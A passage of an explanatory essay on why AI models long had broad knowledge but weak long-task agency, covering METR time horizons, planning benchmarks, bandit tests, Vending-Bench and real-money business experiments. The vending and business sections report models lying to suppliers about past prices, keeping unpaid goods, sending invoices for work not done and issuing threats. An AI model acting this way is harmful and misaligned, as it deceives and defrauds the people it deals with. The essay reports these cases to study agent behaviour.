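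In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models on internet documents instead. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy wrote. The result is an imperfect replica of humanity's documents, which Karpathy calls a ghost to distinguish it from an animal. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds.

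Patel pointed out a weakness in the comparison when he interviewed Karpathy later that month. Evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain about 100 trillion synapses. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one, only the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, such as a newborn zebra's fear of being left behind. A base model has instead read a great deal about dangers such as lions, without facing any itself. Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back, and suggested that models might be better agents with less knowledge, because they rely on it too much in situations unlike anything on the internet.

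But Karpathy had also tried the animals' order himself. At OpenAI, years before there were good language models, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent had to find rewards by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random. This almost never works on a web page, so it had hardly anything to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models. Knowledge coming first therefore looks less like an accident. At least with the methods available, a system needed knowledge of things like booking forms before it could usefully practise filling them in.

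### Sutton's objection about goals

Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person said in some situation, not what would happen in the world if the model acted. Sutton considers having a goal the essence of intelligence and argues that without one, there is no right or wrong thing to say. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was the goal, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

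This objection is right about pretraining. The model's prediction doesn't change the next word in the training text, so pretraining never rewards the model for causing anything to happen. The objection is less convincing for a finished agent, which can get a goal from its instructions and from a reward in later training. Patel argued roughly this, pointing to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, and that a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

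The new training recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* trains models to predict an agent's own words and tool requests but not the tools' responses, because training on those too made later results worse. This is awkward for Sutton, because if learning to predict the world's responses mattered most, one might have expected it to improve results. The finding is narrow, though, and a command's exact output may simply be a poor thing to learn from. Sutton has since credited language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

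### Moravec's paradox, old and new

Moravec's paradox is that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet struggle to match "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". Moravec thought this was because natural selection has had far longer to improve seeing and walking than reasoning. These older skills feel effortless because evolution has made people so good at them, and engineers find them hard to copy for the same reason.

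People have since extended Moravec's paradox beyond its original meaning. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, distinguishes the original point, about how much computation reasoning and perception need, from the popular version, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for computers and vice versa. Karpathy applied the idea to language models after FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was released in late 2024. As quoted in The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*, he said that models could solve hard, closed problems that were laid out neatly, but couldn't carry out long sequences of work that a person would find very easy. He said they were approaching the level of top experts, yet "you wouldn't hire them over a person for the most menial jobs."

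That described the years from 2020 to 2024 well, but Karpathy was describing failures that everyone had already seen, so later events are a better test. In October 2025 he still told Patel that agents, though impressive enough to use every day, "just don't work" as employees, and that fixing them would take about a decade. In June 2026, in a comment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reproduced by Simon Willison, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and included giant research projects in a list of things one could now ask for. This is one expert's impression, and software is only one kind of work. Still, if persistence were hard in the way walking was for robots, it should not have improved so much in eight months.

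The evolutionary explanation doesn't settle how hard long software projects should be for AI, because they require both persistence, an ancient ability that should be hard to reproduce, and programming, a recent one that should be easy. Erdil took the second view, predicting in December 2024 that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research would be automated before work that needs dexterity, such as plumbing or surgery. That prediction has held up well. But Erdil had added a second condition, that AI systems can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and the supply of data may explain much of the prediction's success. Erdil also found the purely evolutionary account inadequate, because basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

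The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in a January 2026 AI as Normal Technology essay, arguing that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, scored for difficulty to people and to machines. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is, and the many that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show a paradox whether or not it holds across all tasks. The paradox also has a poor record of prediction. Its supporters used to cite computer vision as a typical hard problem for machines, until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

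The same criticism applies to the version about persistence, which compares professional exams, where models excel, with projects that take several days, where they used to fail. A different sample would include obscure facts that models misremember and jobs like the monthly payroll, which ordinary software has handled for decades. Language models lacked the ability to keep going sensibly after something unexpected. That is a narrower claim, and it has less to do with how old a skill is.

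Narayanan suggests that the limits on AI reasoning may come partly from a lack of quick, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each one, but nothing can mark millions of legal arguments in the same way. This idea explains the coding agents better than the paradox does, since developers made training on verifiable tasks, such as code with tests, a major new stage in 2025. It also helps explain why Narayanan's remark that AI reasoning in scientific research was still "very much unsolved" has aged less well. The agents produced their proof about fluid motion within the year, in a field where a computer can check the result.

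## How wide the gap was and how far it has closed

Agents sometimes fail at long jobs. Measuring how long a job has to be before they fail makes it possible to tell whether this year's agents get further than last year's. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, takes a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another from only a few examples takes 56 minutes. An engineer needs about eight hours to get a 30-fold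 speedup in a program that tests trading strategies, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

The researchers first pay skilled people to do the tasks and time them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary one. The researchers then put a language model in a scaffold, run it on the same tasks several times, and let a program score the results. Finally they fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the model's successes and failures:

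ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *k* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *H* the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is one half. The logarithm makes every doubling of task length an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

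The shortest tasks on this scale require hardly any agency. Kwa and colleagues describe those that take less than a minute as measuring knowledge that a software engineer would need. Tasks of about a minute start to resemble pieces of real work, and tasks of about an hour start to resemble whole projects that somebody might pay for. As a model moves up the scale, it therefore progresses from knowing things towards completing work.

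### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at around 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon at 80% success is only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that relays METR's results.

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes about 2.45 halvings, and ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) is 1.39, so *k* is about 0.57. For 90% success, ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) is 2.20, which corresponds to about 3.9 halvings, giving a task length of roughly 9 minutes. The same curve implies that GPT-5 would finish about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours, but an employer who wanted a 90% success rate could trust it only with tasks of about nine minutes or less.

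The curve makes failures look more random than they are. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore works less often than a 50% success rate would suggest, because many failures come from something about the task that the model can't handle.

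The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people also often mistake it for the length of time an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by adding separate jobs together. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The 88 hours that OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent on the equations of fluid motion therefore don't translate into a time horizon.

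### From two seconds to twelve hours

The earliest system in the series, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

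Scores on knowledge tests rose much earlier. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from professional law to college physics. GPT-3 got about 44% right in 2020, and GPT-4 got about 86% in March 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get roughly 90% in their own fields. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, GPT-4's horizon on METR's tasks was about four minutes, and a person with near-expert knowledge of 57 subjects could normally work alone for longer than that.

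The two scales have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. But the gap was probably widest around the release of GPT-4. MMLU scores could rise only a few more points after that, while the time horizon grew about 180-fold in the next three years.

Much of that growth came faster than the original trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even so, GPT-5 somewhat disappointed people who expected a sudden jump. The same post gives an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 as one example of what very fast progress might have looked like, and GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

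The next surprise was that progress was faster than expected. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. The leading model on METR's chart was then Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

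| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
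| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out a little less than a year apart. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from 50 minutes to under three hours. It grew to twelve hours, which is nearly four doublings, or one about every three months.

But Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the true figure is at the bottom of that interval, the horizon doubled about every four months over the year, still much faster than the old trend.

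The interval is so wide because METR's suite had few tasks long enough that Opus 4.6 failed them, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January, but it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

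A new set of tests followed on November 20, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some abilities as still improving exponentially, so the growth had not levelled off by late 2026.

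### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's own data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, by letting the relation between human time and difficulty bend to fit the data. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that took a person ten times as long was hardly any harder for the AI systems.

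Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting success on the others. It did better than the standard method on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. A few of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

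This means models improved less than the chart suggests as they moved from GPT-4's four minutes to about a quarter of an hour. The point doesn't apply to the later growth, from half an hour to several hours, because longer tasks in that range really are harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they caution that nobody can assume the relation will stay straight for tasks longer than those in the suite, and the newest models have to be tested on those longer tasks.

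Outside software, the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR itself found a low correlation when it tried the method on video understanding. In several other domains, METR found that time horizons grew exponentially, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single figure covers every kind of task.

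How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real problems in METR's own software as the code's maintainers, who already knew where to look. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's horizons are based on the times of people who are new to the job, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for someone like a new employee or a freelancer.

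Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both.

### The same kind of agent at work

By late 2026, two developers of leading models had published figures on how well their agents performed when used inside the company. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined the research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to agents. It estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the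 code that serves models to users.

On a curve like METR's, 46% success at two to four hours means a 50% horizon of between two and three hours. That is about where METR had put GPT-5 more than a year earlier, and far below its estimate for Opus 4.6. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into horizons on METR's scale. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

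Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours using the best model available on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons inside the companies are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Naam is clearly right that agents do much worse in the office than on the benchmark. METR has warned for some time that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. But the ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The benchmark figures are estimates converted from another index, and they extend well past 16 hours, the point beyond which METR called its own measurements unreliable. The choice of 80% also matters, because at 50% OpenAI's horizon is two or three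 hours rather than 12 minutes.

Differences in whose working time is measured may explain much of the rest. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task that takes them three hours could take an outsider 15 to 54 hours, based on the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. Most of the gap at 50% might then disappear. That ratio comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so it isn't conclusive, but Kwa and colleagues also found that their benchmark agreed with agents' results on METR's internal work once they used contractors' times.

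Naam's claim about slow improvement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's numbers. Naam found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted. But if success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% in seven months amounts to nearly two doublings of the horizon, or one about every four months, which is close to the rate on METR's chart in 2025. Both could be true if agents were getting better at hard tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on easy ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers will presumably give an agent harder tasks when they find it can do more.

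The research group Epoch AI tested agents more directly by giving them the work its own employees do. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included graphic design and planning research projects. Agents had to gather the context themselves and meet the standard Epoch would expect of a person. In an earlier, smaller test, one of Epoch's senior researchers had tried to hand over his job, and the AI failed every task. By October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

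A model can meet two-thirds of the criteria without doing two-thirds of the job. A research plan with the right budget and schedule may be useless if it asks the wrong question. A month later Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

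Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark results look better than this. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do, with no comparison to people, and include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically for the test. Epoch is a single organisation, so its work is a narrow sample, and its standard may be higher than most. But its test covers working out what a good result would be, a part of the job that METR's original tasks mostly left out.

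### Judgment without quick feedback

Narayanan's point about feedback applies to an agent choosing a laboratory's next project. It may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

METR's new suite includes some tasks of this kind, chosen because automating AI research would require them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

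The failure to design a useful test is striking given what the same generation of models can do in mathematics. But the result is coarse. METR's staff presumably want tests that improve on their existing ones, and many human researchers would struggle to design those. A count of zero also doesn't show how close the best design came to being useful.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Designing a study takes a good deal of knowledge about methods, and an expert can often spot a flaw before anyone collects the data. But it may not be clear whether a question was worth asking until other researchers have taken it up.

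Not everyone finds that models lack this sort of taste. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Those analyses concern "experimental research taste", roughly a sense of which experiments to run. If the experiments run on a computer, a model may learn from the results of many of them, which it can't do with questions that take a field years to judge.

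## Describing a plan and carrying it out

By 2023 a chat assistant could write a reasonable-looking plan for almost any project, but early agents such as AutoGPT produced neat to-do lists that they failed to complete. Suppose an agent writes a plan for the retailer's database migration and the migration fails. The plan may have sounded right but been impossible to follow, perhaps because it called for copying the orders before the customers they refer to. The plan may instead have been right, but the agent departed from it, for example by switching off the old system without comparing it with the new one. Or the agent may have chosen the right step but performed it badly, for example by copying the customers into the wrong table.

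The retailer has a broken database in every case, but the cause matters for judging what the model knew. If the model planned well and then acted badly, it had knowledge it couldn't use, whereas if the plan only sounded right, readers mistook fluent description for knowledge.

### Plans that only sound right

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, uses problems with exact rules, so a computer can check the plans. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of coloured blocks into another. The blocks stand on a table or on each other, and only a block with nothing on top of it can move. If the red block is on the blue one and the goal is blue on red, a plan that starts by picking up the blue block sounds plausible but fails at the first step.

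Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 of these problems, with three to five blocks each, and it solved 210. Fifty people tried one problem each, and 39 solved it. The researchers then changed the names in the problems but not the rules, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 renamed problems, and none when the names were random strings.

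The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had matched patterns in familiar wording instead of reasoning about the moves. The people saw only the ordinary version, and some of them would probably have struggled with "attack" and "feast" too. But *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when given the key to the new names, although language models are very good at translating between equivalent wordings.

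The 2023 paper also explains why people had thought that models could plan. Models have broad knowledge of which actions are possible and what each one does. That knowledge is nearly enough to plan a wedding, because booking the florist doesn't stop anyone from booking the band, and readers forgive small mistakes in the plan. But in Blocksworld, one move can block or undo another, and a plan with a single illegal move scores zero.

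GPT-4's failed plans were still partly useful. When a checking program reported the errors, GPT-4 corrected 41 out of 50 failed block plans, in fewer than four rounds on average. It corrected only 5 out of 50 when the problems used misleading names.

*TravelPlanner* (2024) tested agents on a more everyday problem, planning a trip of three, five or seven days. The agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database of around four million entries, according to *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025). Its plan must meet the traveller's stated requirements and eight kinds of common-sense requirement, such as not repeating a restaurant. The test measures both the share of individual requirements met and the share of plans that meet all of them.

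*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, reports that GPT-4 produced an acceptable trip plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. The need to meet every requirement at once could explain part of the difference. A plan with an independent 60% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten about 0.6% of the time. Requirements also conflict, since a better hotel leaves less money for the flight. The test involves both planning and looking things up, so some plans failed because the agent hadn't used the right search tool at the right moment.

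Albayaydh and colleagues report that later reasoning models raised the share of acceptable trips to about 10%, and adding outside programs to check the plans raised it to about 65%. The 65% figure comes from a 2024 paper, so it can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

### Planning scores since GPT-4

Reasoning models also changed the results on PlanBench. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems but only 23.6% of a set that needed 20 to 40 moves. When they gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly called 27 impossible but wrote out a complete plan for 54.

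The small problems soon became too easy to be informative. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems of eight kinds, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The best conventional planning program solved 234 of them, with half an hour for each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and 231 when random strings replaced the names in the problems.

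| Model | Test | Familiar names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small block problems | 35% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600 small block problems | 98% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 harder problems | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder problems | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 harder problems | 68% | 64% |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, which might have let it use remembered solutions. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds, and on those its total fell only from 141 to 134. Memory of particular puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success. The conventional programs still need far less computation, often only seconds on one processor core.

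*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four sets of PlanBench problems, two of which use disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than inside the paper's planning system, so not every recent model has reached this level. But the 2023 finding that models lose their ability to plan when names are disguised no longer holds for the best ones.

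### Naming the best action and taking another

An agent can also work out what to do and then not do it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a 50-turn game in which a model presses one coloured button per turn. Each button gives a random reward with its own average, and the model has to find the good ones while it plays. Pressing the best button so far brings a reward now, but a button the model has hardly tried might be better.

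A standard rule for this problem gives each button a score and presses the highest. In a common version,

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them were on that button. Suppose that after 22 presses, one button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.4 over two. They score about 1.06 and 2.16, so the rule picks the neglected button. A button that nobody has pressed comes before both.

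The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Everitt and colleagues saw something similar when Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended repeated measurements but took only one.

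The model's written work showed that it knew the method, so fluency without knowledge is a poor explanation for its failure. But calculating a score is a narrow kind of knowledge, and the model may have followed the steps without connecting them to the choice it had to make. When the researchers forced it to try every button at the start, it played almost as well as possible. This means it could use information about rewards once it had some, but didn't seek that information out on its own.

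Practising the game through reinforcement learning led the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, to try 12% more of the buttons. Similar training in noughts and crosses raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to share the weakness but didn't test any. Gemma 2 27B dates from 2024 and is small beside DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the 58% is weak evidence of how often a leading agent of 2026 ignores its own reasoning.

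### A simulated vending machine

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving the model a plan. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has the model make its own plan, but an easy one. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails wholesalers, sets prices and asks a second agent to fill the machine. Each task is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, ran each model five times and compared final net worth, including unsold stock.

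Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, finished with $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. Sonnet's results varied widely between runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

Many of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent ordered the machine restocked that morning, before the goods had arrived. Restocking was the right step, and the agent only needed to wait a few hours. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote an email reporting the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, eventually demanding $30,926.50 with one second's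 notice. For about 1,300 messages in one run, o3-mini described its tool requests in ordinary sentences instead of making them.

A full context window doesn't explain these breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and across the models, when the window filled correlated only weakly (0.17) with when sales stopped.

The newer version of the test lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. It counts only money in the bank, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 from the same $500 start, and the company reports that the best models keep working steadily all year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537, up from $35 for Grok 4.3. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon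 Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

*AutoVend* (2026), a related test, warns that final balances reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. Some agents that can keep a business going for a year also use some of that competence to cheat, so part of the money comes from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for.

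### Shops and businesses with real money

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but that the first phase made no profit because mistakes and discounts piled up. According to Anthropic, an employee questioned whether a staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost about $15 online.

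Results improved in the second phase, which had a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra agents in new roles. Since all of these changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

Models have done worse at starting a business from nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and the company immediately cancelled them. A model called Muse chose to stay idle for over 40 hours.

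The newest test of this kind had the same financial result. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money over 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with no sales and an average loss of $89. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that it had spent only $65 per business on advertising.

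Most human founders would probably also have lost money running a new business for only three days. Without a human comparison, these losses are weak evidence that the models planned or acted badly. The fake invoices and the 40-hour sleep are better evidence, because no sensible plan includes them.

### Unused knowledge or fluent description

One way to choose between the two readings is to give the model a hint or a little practice. This should help a lot if the model has the knowledge but can't apply it, and do little if it has only a convincing way of talking.

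By that standard, GPT-4's fluent description had been mistaken for knowledge in the disguised blocks problems. Neither the key to the names nor detailed reports of its errors helped GPT-4 much. With familiar names, it used the same kind of error reports to fix most of its failed plans. GPT-4 seems to have known roughly what a solution looked like without being able to check one.

The other failures look more like cases where the model had the knowledge but didn't use it. Gemma calculated the right button and pressed another. In its best vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked every product and discovered that sales rose at weekends, which the human player never noticed. Yet the same model could stop trading because a delivery was late. A system that only sounded competent would be unlikely to produce that best run, so Sonnet had the ability but couldn't be relied on to use it.

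In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 showed that a model can know how a simulated business works without running it well. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from the original paper that every product has a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It still came only 12th. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers.

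## The autonomous agent projects of 2023

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent without changing the model. They wrote programs that called it repeatedly, gave it tools such as web search and a folder for files, and told it to keep working towards a goal. If GPT-4 was already competent at long tasks and lacked only a way to act, these programs should have enabled it to complete them.

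The two best-known programs came out three days apart. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh, put AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI on April 2. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an enthusiastic essay from that April, AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines of code and the first BabyAGI had fewer than 150.

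AutoGPT was partly inspired by a safety test. Before GPT-4's release, ARC Evals (later METR) tested whether the model could act on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in the document it published with the model. ARC Evals reports in *Managing risks of our own work* that Richards, AutoGPT's creator, credited this description as an inspiration. The group thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had developed independently.

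### AutoGPT's loop

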